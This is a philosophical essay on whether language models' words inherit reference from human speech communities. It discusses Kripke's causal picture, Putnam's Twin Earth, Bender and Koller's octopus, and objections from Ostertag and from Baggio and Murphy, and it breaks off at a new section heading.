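# Do Language Models' Words Inherit Reference from the Human Linguistic Community?

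## What does it mean for a word to refer, and why might a model's words fail to?

Reference is the relation between a word and the thing, kind or property it stands for. "Kyoto" refers to a city and "water" to a liquid. Philosophers have argued for more than a century about what sets up this relation, and the argument now extends to language models. These systems, which underlie chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from text written by people and then produce new text. One view is that when a model prints "Kyoto", the word stands for the city, just as it does in a newspaper. The opposing view is that the model has produced a string of characters that readers take for a name.

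*Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (Mandelkern and Linzen 2023) introduces the question with two cases adapted from the philosopher Hilary Putnam. At a picnic, ants wander through the sand, and their trail happens to form the English sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". At the same moment, a text message with the same sentence arrives from Luke, who is taking a logic class. The sentence is false, because Kurt Gödel, not the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, proved that arithmetic is incomplete. Luke has made a mistake about Peano, which he could not have done unless his word "Peano" referred to Peano. The ants have made no mistake, because they have not said anything. A picnicker can read the trail as a sentence, but then the meaning comes from the picnicker. The question is whether a language model that prints the sentence makes a false statement about Peano, as Luke does,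 or only produces a pattern that looks like one, as the ants do.

Why a model's words might fail to refer depends partly on how the model learns to produce them. A language model is an artificial neural network, a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called weights. Its developers cut text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and train the network to estimate P(tokenᵢ | token₁, …, tokenᵢ₋₁), the probability of each possible next token given the tokens before it. After "To be or not to", a trained model might give "be" the highest probability. An algorithm adjusts the weights to improve these estimates, repeating this over a body of text that often runs to trillions of words (Millière and Buckner, *The Philosophy of Language Models*, 2026). To write, the model picks a likely token, adds it to the text and repeats the process with the longer text. Developers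 then give the model post-training, further training on sample conversations and on answers that people have ranked, so that it follows instructions rather than merely continuing the text it receives. In the first and much larger stage of training, a text-only model learns from text alone.

### Words, speakers and the octopus

Mandelkern and Linzen ask whether a model's words refer, and they leave aside whether the model itself does. The distinction comes from Saul Kripke's *Speaker's Reference and Semantic Reference* (1977). Semantic reference is what a word stands for in a language, and speaker's reference is what a speaker means to pick out by using it. The two usually coincide, but they can differ when a speaker makes a mistake. Somebody sees Jones raking leaves in the distance, takes him for Smith, and remarks that Smith is raking the leaves. In one sense the speaker is talking about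 Jones, but the name "Smith" still stands for Smith, and the speaker will take the remark back on learning who it was.

What a whole sentence means can also differ from what a speaker means by it. The course notes *Kripke on Donnellan* give the example of a speaker who says that the cops are around the corner and means that it is time to leave. It is far from obvious that a model means to pick out anything, and a sceptic about machine minds will deny that it does. Denying that a model has speaker's reference still leaves open whether its words have semantic reference, unless semantic reference requires a speaker with something in mind.

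The most common reason for doubting that a model's words refer is the grounding objection, the claim that a system trained only on text cannot connect its words to the world. Such a system has never seen or tasted an apple and could not sort apples from oranges. It has learned which words tend to appear near "apple". Someone trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese-only dictionary would face a similar problem, because each entry explains Chinese words using more Chinese words without connecting any of them to the things they name.

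The computational linguists Bender and Koller (2020) gave the best-known argument of this family in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding). They define form as any observable realisation of language, such as marks on a page or movements of the mouth. They define meaning as a relation M ⊆ E × I, a set of pairs (e, i) in which e is an expression and i is a communicative intent that e can evoke, and understanding as recovering i from e. A language also has a second relation, C ⊆ E × S, which pairs each expression with its conventional meaning s, the part that stays constant across uses. Both relations connect expressions to things outside language, such as a window that someone wants open or a person's date of birth. Bender and Koller claim that training data containing only expressions does not contain enough information for a model to learn either relation.

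In their illustration, two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and chat by telegraph through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and cannot see the islands, but it is good at statistics and in time learns to predict how B will answer A. One day it cuts the cable and answers in B's place. Small talk goes well. Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends instructions for building one and asks B how it went. The octopus has never encountered a coconut or a rope and does not know which objects the words refer to. It replies "Cool idea, great job!", which B used to say in similar-looking exchanges, and A accepts the reply because A supplies the meaning. Finally, a bear attacks A, who has only some sticks and begs for advice on making a weapon. Bender and Koller say the octopus fails here because helping would require it to map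 words onto sticks and bears.

They support this with a smaller example, in which a model is trained on all the well-formed Java code on GitHub, without being shown what any program does when it runs, and is then asked to run one. They agree that the test is unfair because of what the training data leave out, and say that this is their point. In their view, more data of the same sort would not help the model, just as listening for longer would not help the octopus.

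The octopus story has turned out to be a poor forecast of how language models behave. Bender and Koller tried the bear emergency on GPT-2, a model from 2019, which replied, "You're not going to get away with this!" Leading models now match or exceed people on tests of graduate-level science and programming, and Millière and Buckner report that they reliably pass short, controlled Turing tests, in which a judge has to tell machine from human in conversation. This does not quite refute Bender and Koller, who restricted their claim to systems trained only to predict strings and allowed that a system could learn something of meaning from data that contain more than bare form. Post-training may well supply such data, and so may code that includes tests of its own inputs and outputs. *Occam's Razor and Bender and Koller's Octopus* (Guerzhoy, 2024) offers materials for teaching undergraduates about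 the dispute, including the counterarguments.

Bender and Koller argue about what a system can *learn*. Mandelkern and Linzen ask what its words *stand for*, and they note that one can settle the first question without settling the second. Even if we accept that the octopus could not pick a coconut out of a row of fruit, the word "coconut" in its messages fails to refer to coconuts only if reference requires the word's user to have that ability or some other knowledge of coconuts.

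### How much a speaker has to know

Until about 1970, most philosophers of language thought that a speaker needed such knowledge, at least for names, because they held the description theory of reference. In the version that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reference* (2003) connects with Gottlob Frege and Bertrand Russell, a speaker who uses a name N refers to an object x when the speaker thinks of N as the one and only F, for some description F, and x really is the one and only F.

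The theory is attractive partly because it fits how people clear up confusion about names. If a friend says that Boris likes to party and you know two people named Boris, you ask which one, and "the former Prime Minister" answers the question. The theory also explains how "Hesperus is Phosphorus" can be informative. Both names refer to the planet Venus, so if a name meant nothing beyond its bearer, the sentence would mean only that Venus is Venus. If the names carry descriptions, it means that a bright body in the evening sky is the same as a bright body in the morning sky, which people had to discover.

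In the 1950s John Searle and P. F. Strawson replaced the theory's single description with a cluster of descriptions, to allow for speakers' mistakes. Kripke wrote this version out as a series of theses about a speaker A and a name X, so that he could test them, in *Naming and Necessity*, his lectures from January 1970.

- The properties that A believes X to have make up a family, the φ's.
- A believes that one of the φ's, or several jointly, pick out a single individual.
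- If most of the φ's, or a weighted most, are true of exactly one object y, then y is the referent of X.
- If this vote yields no unique object, X does not refer.

Under two further theses, the statement "If X exists, X has most of the φ's" is something A knows independently of any evidence, and it is a necessary truth. To keep the whole account from being circular, Kripke added the condition that the properties in the vote must not depend on the notion of reference in a way that nobody could eliminate.

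The thesis about necessity is easy to refute. Aristotle might have died in infancy or taken up another trade, so it is not a necessary truth that he did most of the things we remember him for. A description theorist can accept this by giving up the claim that the description is the name's meaning, while still holding that it fixes what the name refers to. Kripke's argument from ignorance and error, which is the one that matters for machines, also targets this weaker claim.

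People can refer to someone without knowing enough to identify him. Many can say only that Richard Feynman was a physicist or something like that. The same description fits Murray Gell-Mann, and nothing they believe about Feynman distinguishes him from Gell-Mann. Yet when they ask "Who is Feynman?", they are asking about Feynman. Knowing what someone is famous for does not always help either. Someone who identifies Einstein as the discoverer of relativity, and relativity as Einstein's theory, has given a circular identification, which Kripke's condition forbids.

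Speakers can also refer to someone they are wrong about. Many people have heard only one thing about Gödel, that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. Kripke imagines that an obscure man named Schmidt did the work and Gödel got hold of the manuscript. The description would then fit Schmidt. A description theorist would have to say that people who know only this about "Gödel" have been talking about Schmidt all along, and that they speak the truth when they say Gödel proved the theorem. That seems wrong, because they seem to have been saying something false about Gödel.

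Kripke also had ordinary cases, which help if one distrusts a verdict about such a fanciful one. Many people think of Peano as the discoverer of the axioms for the natural numbers that carry his name. Kripke had heard that Richard Dedekind found them earlier and that Peano credited him in a footnote which readers ignored. Nobody concludes that "Peano" has been a name for Dedekind. Similarly, people who know Columbus only as the first European to land in America are not using his name to refer to some Norseman who landed earlier. A name can refer even when the beliefs associated with it fit no one. Biblical scholars who hold that Jonah was a real prophet also hold that the story of the fish and nearly everything else in the book are legend.

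Mandelkern and Linzen suppose that Luke has read one very short article about Peano, consisting of a single false sentence, which he then repeats. His only substantive belief about Peano is actually true of Gödel, and he has no way of telling the two apart. His message is still about Peano, so something other than Luke's information about Peano must make his word refer to him.

### Baptisms, chains and experts

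Kripke's account belongs to metasemantics, the study of what makes it the case that words have the meanings and referents they have. On this account, the use of a name begins with a baptism, in which somebody first attaches the name to a thing. Parents name a baby and talk about the child to their friends, other people meet the child, and the name spreads "from link to link as if by a chain". A speaker at the far end of this causal chain refers to the person at its beginning, without needing to know anything that singles the person out or to remember who passed the name on. A description can fix what the name refers to at the baptism. Urbain Le Verrier may have named Neptune before anyone had seen it, as whichever planet was disturbing the orbits of certain others. People who later picked up the name did not have to learn that description.

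In the causal theory of reference, the causes that matter are those that link one use of a name to earlier ones. The label "causal theory" can suggest that a name refers to whatever caused someone to utter it, a misunderstanding Raatikainen corrects in *Theories of Reference*. If a friend's question causes me to say "Aristotle", I am not referring to the question. Similarly, the fact that a user's prompt and a great deal of arithmetic caused a model to print "Peano" does not by itself determine what the word stands for.

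Kripke called his account a picture rather than a theory, with some reason, because not every chain preserves reference. The name "Santa Claus" goes back to a historical saint, but children who use it today are probably not talking about him. If someone hears of Napoleon and gives the name to a pet aardvark, the new use is linked to the emperor but does not refer to him. Kripke explained this by requiring that a hearer intend to keep the reference of the person from whom the name came. A name's reference can also change over time. Gareth Evans pointed out that "Madagascar" apparently once named part of the African mainland and through some confusion became the name of the island, although nobody ever baptised the island with it. Michael Devitt, who summarises his solution in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reference* (1998), argues that people ground a name in its bearer each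 time they apply it to the thing in front of them, so enough new groundings can change what it refers to.

Putnam made a related argument about words for substances. He imagined a planet, Twin Earth, that is just like ours except that the liquid in its lakes and taps is another compound, XYZ, instead of H₂O. XYZ looks and tastes like water and quenches thirst, and the inhabitants call it "water". In 1750, before chemists on either planet could tell the two liquids apart, a speaker on Earth and a twin on Twin Earth would have had the same beliefs about what they called "water" and described it in the same words. Yet the English word referred to H₂O and the Twin English word to XYZ.

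Mandelkern and Linzen argue that chemists discovered what water was and did not give the word a new meaning. This answers a possible objection, that the two words stood for the same thing in 1750 and came to differ only through the chemists' work. If they are right, the words already differed in 1750 because each community had been dealing with a different liquid, though no one on either planet could have known it yet.

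Suppose, with Putnam, that an ordinary speaker has no belief that distinguishes elms from beeches and could not tell them apart in a park. If the speaker points at an elm and says "This is a beech", we count the statement as false, so the speaker's word "beech" must already refer to beeches. This is partly because the speech community, the group of speakers whose shared practice fixes what a word stands for, has long used the word for those trees. It is also because the speaker defers to people who know trees, using "beech" for whatever they use it for. Putnam called this the division of linguistic labour, and it is widespread. For example, most people who order chanterelles could not reliably identify them in the wild.

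These cases support externalism, the view that what a word or thought is about depends partly on facts outside the individual, such as history and community. (Tyler Burge extended the point from words to the contents of people's thoughts.) Externalism weakens the grounding objection, which is that a text-only system's words fail to refer because the system has no contact with things, no experience of them, and no ability to sort them. Luke lacks all of this for Peano, and a city-dweller may lack all of it for elms. If their words refer anyway, the same lack in a machine does not by itself show that its words fail to refer.

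A text-only model would still have to borrow reference on a larger scale than Luke does. Luke has never met Peano, but he has met people, numbers of things, and other students of logic, while the model has met nothing. Human speakers can borrow the reference of one word after another while relying on other words they can apply for themselves, but this does not prove that a speaker could borrow the reference of every word.

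### What description theorists say now

"We're all externalists now," the philosopher Sawyer told the New Statesman (2025), crediting Twin Earth with shifting the whole discipline. The remark captures the general mood but slightly exaggerates the agreement. The main surviving rival is modern descriptivism, whose defenders try to answer Kripke's examples with better descriptions. Some add "actual" or "actually" to the old descriptions, as in "the man who actually taught Alexander". This accounts for the fact that Aristotle might have done something else, but it doesn't explain how a speaker who has never heard of Alexander can refer to Aristotle. Other descriptions are about language itself ("the person people call 'Peano'") or about the chain of uses that passed the name to the speaker ("whoever stands at the origin of the uses from which I got this name").

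The last of these is clever because it turns whatever Kripke's picture says about a case into a description. Robert Nozick had warned Kripke of a similar move, pointing out that if any theory correctly states the conditions for being a name's referent, then the referent is, trivially, the thing that meets those conditions. On this view Luke has an identifying description of Peano after all, though a thin one.

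According to Bianchi (2019), most descriptivists are motivated by the idea that speakers must have a kind of control, through what they know, over what they refer to. Devitt, who rejects descriptivism, agrees about the motive. If chains that nobody can survey determine reference, people may have no privileged knowledge of what they are talking about, and many philosophers find that unacceptable.

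Kripke had already argued against simpler proposals. One was that "Gödel" refers to the man to whom people attribute the theorem. If everyone in a community used the name that way, the account would be circular, because no one would yet have attributed the theorem to anybody. Strawson had suggested that a speaker can rely on someone else's use of the name, so that by "Gödel" I mean the man whom Joe calls "Gödel". But people forget their sources or get them wrong. Suppose I learned "Cicero" from people who were talking about the Roman orator, but now wrongly believe I learned it from Jones, who uses the name for a German spy. Strawson's rule implies that I refer to the spy, when it seems clear that I refer to the orator.

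That example doesn't count against a description of the actual chain, whatever it was, so objections to this description have to be of another kind. Raatikainen points out that no such description could be used at a baptism, when there is no earlier use to describe. He also says the real disagreement is about later uses of the name, because a descriptivist needs some description to be present each time a speaker uses it and a causal theorist does not. I think the second point is the stronger objection, since the chain already determines the referent and the description only adds that the speaker must have a thought about the chain.

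Descriptivists are right, however, that pointing at a tiger and saying "tiger" cannot fix which kind the word stands for, because the same animal is also a feline, a mammal and a striped animal. Devitt and Kim Sterelny accept that whoever introduces a name must have at least a general category in mind, and they call their own theory partly descriptive.

If Kripke's picture is right, whether a language model's word "Peano" refers to Peano depends mainly on whether the model's use of it belongs to a chain that leads back to him. If a causal descriptivist is right, something inside the model must also amount to associating the word with "whoever the writers of my training text were calling 'Peano'". Strawson's proposal requires less of the individual. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains it, members of a group can refer by a name so long as the pooled descriptions of the group's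 experts mostly fit one object. Here too, whether a model's words refer depends largely on whether it counts as a member of the group.

A person who asks a model about a medicine's side effects relies on the medicine's name standing for the same drug in the question and the reply. If it does, a wrong answer is a false statement about that drug, which the person can check and correct. Otherwise, the reply isn't about any drug, and the reader supplies any meaning it seems to have, as with the ants.

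## Can training text pass human reference on to a model?

Language models learn the name "Peano" from text that people wrote to talk about Peano. Mandelkern and Linzen argue in four steps that this undermines the grounding objection.

1. What a word refers to rests on its natural history, which is their term for the causal and historical links between a speech community's use of the word and its referent. It does not rest on what the individual user believes, has experienced or can recognise, as the case of Luke shows.
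2. The strings in a model's training text have natural histories of this kind, because people had been using them to refer.
3. So it is false that a model gets only form. It gets forms with histories of referential use, and those histories fix what the forms stand for whether or not anyone can trace them. The grounding objection therefore has a false premise.
4. The open question is whether the model's own use of "Peano" connects with that history in the right way, as Luke's does. It would if the model belonged to the speech community that uses the name for Peano.

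Mandelkern and Linzen agree that a shape by itself does not determine a referent. They deny only that a model gets nothing more than shapes. Luke, too, got only a string of characters when he read his one-sentence article. His word refers to Peano even though he wrongly thinks its history leads back to whoever proved that arithmetic is incomplete.

Step 3 is about a model's training text, though, and the question is whether the words the model produces refer. If someone photocopies Luke's message, the name on the copy still stands for Peano. But a model usually composes new sentences, which may appear nowhere in its training text. Step 4 concerns whether the history of the old strings carries over to the new ones, and Mandelkern and Linzen say they have no decisive considerations either way. They claim to have removed an obstacle to the view that models' words refer, but not to have proved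 it.

Mandelkern and Linzen also reworded step 4. In the preprint, they ask whether the model is part of a linguistic community whose uses of "Peano" trace back to him. In the published paper, they ask whether the model's use of the name traces back to him through the right kind of causal chain, and they treat membership in the community as one way to secure such a chain. The later version is easier to defend because it allows that a model's words might refer even if the model belongs to no linguistic community.

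*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists this argument as one of three kinds of reply to sceptics. The second, from Piantadosi and Hill, is that meaning lies largely in the relations between concepts and may not require reference. The third, from Pavlick, is that researchers should settle the question by studying models' internals. In a 2022 survey of natural language processing researchers, about half agreed that a text-only model could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

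### What it takes to belong

In favour of membership, Mandelkern and Linzen mention that systems such as ChatGPT speak and interact in apparently ordinary ways, which makes them look more like Luke than like the ants. But membership depends on a system's history, so how it behaves now is slightly odd evidence of membership. Baggio and Murphy, in *On the referential capacity of language models* (2024), imagine a model that has learned only from ant trails that happened to spell out English sentences. They ask whether it would have any philosophical significance, even if it were as fluent and accurate as a model trained on Wikipedia, and they evidently think not. An externalist can agree, because only the Wikipedia model got its words from people who were talking about things, even if the two models have identical weights and print identical sentences. So fluency can't be enough for membership,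 and a system must also have picked up its words from the community.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, reject Mandelkern and Linzen's conclusion but state the principle behind it, which they call weak deference. Under this principle, a use of an expression has its conventional meaning if the user acquired the expression by interacting with a community that has a history of using it for the same things. Whether a model meets this condition depends largely on what counts as interacting. People don't respond to a model's output until post-training, when they begin to rate its replies. Mandelkern and Linzen report that Butlin made a similar distinction in 2021, arguing that externalism supports reference for chatbots but not for plain language models. However, people do acquire names from books whose authors never hear from them, so one-way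 contact can at least pass on the reference of a single word.

A critic could be stricter and require members to draw the inferences that other members draw. Someone who can't tell an elm from a beech can still infer "This is a tree" from "This is an elm". Mandelkern and Linzen reply that such inferences can't be sufficient for reference, since people on Earth and Twin Earth draw the same inferences from "water" but refer to different liquids. They allow that some inferences may be necessary. But this requirement should be the easiest for language models to meet, because they learn the links between words from text, and the grounding objection was about links between words and the world. Models have since become so good at reasoning in words that this reply is hard to contest.

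A model may also belong to too many speech communities for its words to have determinate reference. The word "boot" means footwear in Toronto but can also mean the luggage space of a car in London, and a model's training text includes both usages. Mandelkern and Linzen accept that a model is probably part of many speech communities. In a note to the preprint, they add that this could make the reference of its words highly indeterminate, but that the same plausibly holds for people on a smaller scale. The difference in scale may matter, because a person usually knows whom they are talking to and where, while a model may have only the conversation as evidence.

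They also discuss whether a member must intend to use words as the others do, and they leave that open.

Mandelkern and Linzen close with a thought experiment about Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber. His only contact with the outside is a screen that displays text and lets him reply through his brainwaves. He gradually becomes an apparently competent user of it, writing things like "Get me out of here!" and "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". Mandelkern and Linzen expect most people to say that Izzy has joined our speech community and that his "Peano" refers to Peano. How he managed this would be a mystery if reference required experience of things, but an externalist can explain it by the chains that run through the community and connect his words to the world.

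Unlike Luke, Izzy has borrowed the reference of nearly all his words at once, so his case helps with the doubt about whether a speaker could borrow it for every word. It helps less with doubts about machines. Izzy is a person with a human brain who wants to get out, and when he writes "me" and "here", those words already have a person and a place to refer to. He also exchanges messages with people while he is learning. And the story assumes that he could learn a language this way, which Bender and Koller deny about a machine that sees only text. The case does make it plausible that isolation from the world doesn't by itself prevent reference. But someone who thinks that reference requires a mind with something to say can accept that Izzy's words refer and still deny that ChatGPT's do.

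### Why H₂O and not oxygen?

The philosopher Gary Ostertag argues against step 1 in *Language Models and Externalism* (2025). He uses "naïve externalism" for the view that a word's natural history grounds its reference without help from speakers' beliefs or intentions. He grants that Mandelkern and Linzen do not explicitly endorse this view, but they treat it as a promising way to show that models' words refer, and he argues that it cannot establish that conclusion.

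Ostertag starts from a theory of explanation. When people ask why something happened, they have an alternative in mind, so "Why P?" is short for "Why P rather than Q?" The philosopher Peter Lipton held that the answer has to cite a cause of P that has nothing corresponding to it in the history of not-Q. Ostertag's example is paresis, a disease that develops only in people with untreated syphilis, and in only about one in ten of them. Suppose John has paresis and José and Maryan do not. If John was the only one of the three with untreated syphilis, that explains why he got paresis and they didn't, even though most people with untreated syphilis never get it. It wouldn't explain why John got paresis and a fourth person with untreated syphilis didn't.

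Let H(x) mean that x occurs in the natural history of the word "water" on Earth, and assume that there is no XYZ in our part of the universe. H(H₂O) is true and H(XYZ) is false, so an externalist can use this difference to explain why "water" refers to H₂O and not to XYZ. But H cannot explain why "water" refers to H₂O and not to oxygen. Every molecule of H₂O contains an oxygen atom, so oxygen was there whenever anyone named water, drank it or pointed at it, and H(oxygen) is also true.

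Ostertag then argues that we cannot distinguish H₂O from oxygen by saying that our uses of "water" trace back causally only to H₂O. Any sample of H₂O at the end of a causal chain also contains oxygen. Adding that the chain ends in a baptism does not help, because oxygen was present at the baptism too.

Deference looks more promising, but two ways of explaining reference by it fail. English speakers as a whole can't defer to themselves, so they would have to defer to experts, in this case chemists. Ostertag points out that if chemists are disposed to say "water" when H₂O is present, they are also disposed to say it when oxygen is present. A more careful proposal is that chemists say "water" only when a pure sample of H₂O is present. The same isn't true of pure oxygen, so this would distinguish the two, but the proposal is false because chemists sometimes ask for a glass of drinking water.

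The proposal could be limited to what chemists say in purely scientific communication. Ordinary speakers would then have to defer to chemists' scientific uses of "water" and ignore their everyday uses, such as asking for a drink. Ostertag doubts that a naïve externalist, who avoids all talk of beliefs and discriminating abilities, can explain how speakers do this. Scientific usage also varies, as in an example he quotes from Michael Weisberg, a philosopher of chemistry. A chemist who asks for more warm water for a water bath wants something that is mostly H₂O with roughly the normal mix of isotopes, which are heavier and lighter forms of the same element. A chemist measuring a reaction that is sensitive to isotopes would use the same word for something else. Deferring to chemists will not select a single chemical kind if they do not use "water" for one.

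Ostertag argues that "because our use of it traces back to H₂O" stops explaining why "water" refers to H₂O once everyone in the discussion knows that our use traces back to oxygen just as much. This seems right as a reply to the possible objection that someone explaining why "water" refers to H₂O doesn't have to address every alternative that might be raised.

However, Ostertag mostly considers proposals about occasions on which people call something water, and he gives too little attention to the occasions on which they refuse to, which are just as much a part of the word's history. Dry sand is about half oxygen by weight, and desert air is about a fifth oxygen, but travellers in a desert say that they can find no water. Speakers apply the word to H₂O and withhold it from many other things that contain oxygen, a pattern that fits H₂O far better than oxygen. Ostertag might answer that the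 pattern depends on people's ability to tell water from sand, and that naïve externalism cannot rely on such abilities. But Mandelkern and Linzen only need to say that an *individual* can use a word without having them. When Putnam argued that most of us leave it to others to recognise elms, he assumed that the others could do it.

### The same problem for human words

The pattern of when speakers apply a word and when they withhold it does not rule out every other candidate for what the word stands for. Kim Sterelny named this the *qua* problem in 1983, from the Latin word for "as". It arises for a word applied to a tiger, which is also a feline and a mammal, and it arises for proper names too. *The Qua Problem and the Proposed Solutions* (Jutronić 2019) uses an example from Michael Devitt, whose cat Nana might be peering around a corner when someone names her. The namer sees part of the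 cat for a moment, but the name stands for the whole cat throughout her life.

Ostertag's puzzle about oxygen is similar, but the rival referent is an ingredient of the sample instead of a wider kind. *Symbol grounding in computational systems* (2025) likewise argues that uses of "gold" are causally connected with jewellers' shops and chemistry textbooks as well as with the metal, and that nothing marks any one connection as the right one. It concludes that speakers must want to refer to the metal.

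Ostertag's objection also applies to people, because it concerns why our own word "water" refers to H₂O. If history alone cannot explain that, the word must get its reference partly from something else, and since the word does refer, people must have it. To know whether the objection counts against models, we need some idea of what people have and whether every user of a word needs it.

Devitt and Sterelny suggest that the namer has a general category in mind. "Let us call this liquid 'water'" would then rule out oxygen, which is a gas at any temperature where people drink water. But Reinikainen (2024), in *Defending the pure causal-historical theory of reference fixing for natural kind terms*, asks how the word for the general category got its own reference. If that took a still more general category, the same question arises for that category's word. Children also learn "dog" before "animal",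 which they couldn't do if they needed the meaning of "animal" to fix the reference of "dog".

Sterelny had earlier proposed that the namer must be able to recognise members of the kind fairly reliably. Richard Miller objected that someone who can pick out kangaroos can thereby pick out hopping marsupials and tourist attractions. On Miller's own theory, the word attaches to a particular kind because the animal gave the speaker this ability by being a member of that kind. Jutronić finds this unhelpful, because the animal is a kangaroo and a marsupial at the same time.

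Max Deutsch argues that the qua problem is an illusion because causes work through only some of their properties. When hot acid cracks a glass beaker, the crack is due to the acid's heat, not its acidity. Similarly, when Adam sees a large animal in the forest and says "I dub this an 'elephant'", the animal causes him to say this by being an elephant, not by being loud. Papic (2024), in *Why the qua Problem has not Been Dissolved*, replies that this leaves too many causes. The animal's size and location were also causes, since Adam would not have spoken if it had been microscopic or on the other side of the globe, but "elephant" doesn't mean "large thing near Adam". Several causes can break a beaker together, but a word needs one referent. Adam's intention to name something was also a cause, and Papic suspects that the best solution is to appeal to the content of such intentions.

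Reinikainen tries to do without intentions. Some properties of a kind explain most of its others. Water's molecular structure, for example, explains its boiling point, its freezing point and why so many things dissolve in it. Reinikainen argues that a word attaches to whichever property explains most of what the namer could perceive in the sample. This neatly answers Ostertag, though Reinikainen wasn't writing about models. Being H₂O explains why the stuff in the lake behaves as it does, and merely containing oxygen does not, since sand contains oxygen too. Reinikainen admits that the proposal doesn't explain why a word names a kind and not a temporal slice of it, and does not apply it to highly theoretical words such as "electron". Jutronić expects the final answer to come from brain science, and Devitt has wondered whether the problem belongs to psychology more than to philosophy.

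Philosophers have not agreed on a solution, but nearly all of these proposals are about how a word first gets its referent. Reinikainen, following Devitt, calls this grounding and distinguishes it from borrowing, in which later speakers take over a word that already has a referent. Luke did not have to settle whether "Peano" names a whole man or a temporal part of one, because other people had somehow settled it before he read the article. If a model borrows its words, it doesn't have to solve the *qua* problem either.

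The objection does show that Mandelkern and Linzen's step 1 is too strong if "natural history" means only causal involvement in a word's use. A word's natural history also has to include what people were using the word for. Adding this would make a theory of how words first came to refer circular, because it would use reference to explain reference, but it doesn't make an account of inheritance circular. An heir can show that a house passed to her without a theory of how anybody first came to own land. Mandelkern and Linzen need only the claim about inheritance to meet the grounding objection.

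Ostertag could answer that borrowing has its own requirement, since Kripke said that the borrower must intend to keep the word's reference. The objection to models would then be that they lack intentions, and the argument would no longer depend on oxygen. His conclusion fits this reading. He accepts that nothing in principle prevents models' outputs from referring if models can have referential intentions or if reference does not require deference, but he doubts that either condition holds.

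Some writers sympathetic to inheritance want more than a chain. In *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, Rhee (2026) accepts that a chain may keep a word connected to its referent, but objects that it doesn't explain how a model using the name "Paris" can tell Paris in France from Paris in Texas. Rhee also describes Coelho Mollo and Millière's view that a model's internal states must carry information about the world, and that some selection process must have given them that function. Rhee's objection is mostly about how a model uses an inherited word rather than what the word stands for, and a speaker may use "elm" clumsily while still referring to elms.

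### Do words refer to things at all?

Ostertag agrees with Mandelkern and Linzen that human words refer to things in the world, but disagrees with them about what makes them do so. Baggio and Murphy reject the assumption that words refer at all. They are internalists, who hold that a word's meaning depends on the speaker's mind and not on a link between the word and an external object. In their view, a word is something like an instruction to other systems in the brain, such as those for planning and reasoning. They think people can communicate because their individual mental languages overlap enough, not because they share a language whose words are tied to things.

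Baggio and Murphy nevertheless think Mandelkern and Linzen have asked an important question. Suppose a model writes a biography of Peano that is partly true and partly false. If its "Peano" doesn't refer to anyone, we can't call those parts true or false. "Peano taught in Bologna" would be false only under a reader's interpretation, and readers could interpret it differently. Baggio and Murphy worry that sceptics like Bender and Koller make truth depend too much on the reader.

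Baggio and Murphy also criticize the argument's scope. They accept that it applies to a narrow class of expressions like Mandelkern and Linzen's examples, which are names and words for natural kinds. But they ask what "democracy", "love" or "mathematics" would trace back to, if not to concepts in people's minds. "Here" and "now" depend on the speaker's place and time, and it is unclear where a language model is. Mandelkern and Linzen can concede much of this. They were arguing against the claim that text-only training prevents words from referring, and that claim is false if a model's words "Peano" and "water" refer. Names and kind words also matter most for many practical purposes, such as checking a statement about a drug or a city.

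Baggio and Murphy further object that models process tokens, which need not have a history of use. One of OpenAI's tokenisers splits "motionlessness" into "motion" and "lessness", and English speakers have never used "lessness" as a word. This objection is weaker, because what matters is the history of the whole word. A printer forms the name "Peano" from dots of ink that have no history of referring to him, but the printed name still refers to him.

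Baggio and Murphy's deeper criticism is that the world does not contain the things our sentences would have to correspond to. Suppose John and James are chasing each other. We might say that John chased James athletically but not skilfully, and that James chased John skilfully but not athletically. If both sentences described one event, that event would be both skilful and unskilful, which is impossible. From this they conclude that the sentences reflect how human minds divide things up. An externalist could answer that two chases were going on at once, or that the skill belonged to James and not to the event. Even if neither answer works, the example concerns adverbs and events, and does not show that "Peano" has no relation to Peano.

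Baggio and Murphy apply their view to names. They agree that Luke's message is false, but only according to our internal models of the world. They say the ants' trail and Luke's message give our language faculty the same kind of data. In their view, the difference is in us, because we suspect that Luke meant something, though we can't rule out that a virus on the phone produced the message. They side with P. F. Strawson, who held in 1950 that people, rather than words, refer.

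It is hard to see how internal models could make Luke's sentence false. In Luke's own model of the world, Peano did prove that arithmetic is incomplete. Our models differ from his, but being outnumbered doesn't make his sentence false. In Kripke's story about Schmidt, everybody's model of the world has Gödel proving the theorem, yet "Gödel proved it" is false because of something Gödel did, or failed to do, that nobody knows about. Similarly, if a virus wrote the message, we were mistaken in thinking that Luke had told us something. We could not be mistaken about this if our own reaction made the difference between a message and a mere pattern.

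Strawson's slogan also fits badly with slips of the tongue. In *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, Stone and Stojnić (2026) imagine a speaker who wants to say that cats belong to the family Felidae but says "rats" by accident. The sentence is false and would lose the speaker a point in a quiz, even though the speaker didn't mean to say anything about rats. Stone and Stojnić take this to show that a word has its public meaning even when the speaker had something else in mind. An internalist can reply that the speaker picked the wrong word from a mental dictionary, and that the word's meaning was still in the speaker's head. The slip is therefore evidence against tying meaning to intentions, and the case of Schmidt is better evidence against locating it in the head. Internalists contest such thought experiments, and Baggio and Murphy cite several critics of Twin Earth.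 Stone himself was once more sceptical about machines. In 2006 he and two colleagues argued that externalism did not support reference for the language systems of that time.

Baggio and Murphy want to keep the ability to call a model's statements true or false, so they suggest that a model's text is *about* electrons even though it doesn't refer to them. On their view, the text is about whatever it would have been about if a human had produced it. This is close to what Mandelkern and Linzen were asking for. They never claimed that the model itself refers, and if a model's sentence can be about Peano and false, it already differs from the ants' trail in the way that interested them. But the suggestion doesn't yet distinguish the model from the ants, because if a human had written "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete" in the sand, that would have been about Peano too. To exclude the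 ants, Baggio and Murphy would have to add a condition that the model's sentence meets and the trail doesn't. The obvious candidate is that the model got the name from people who were using it to talk about Peano.

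## Do theories of reference made for humans need changing for machines?

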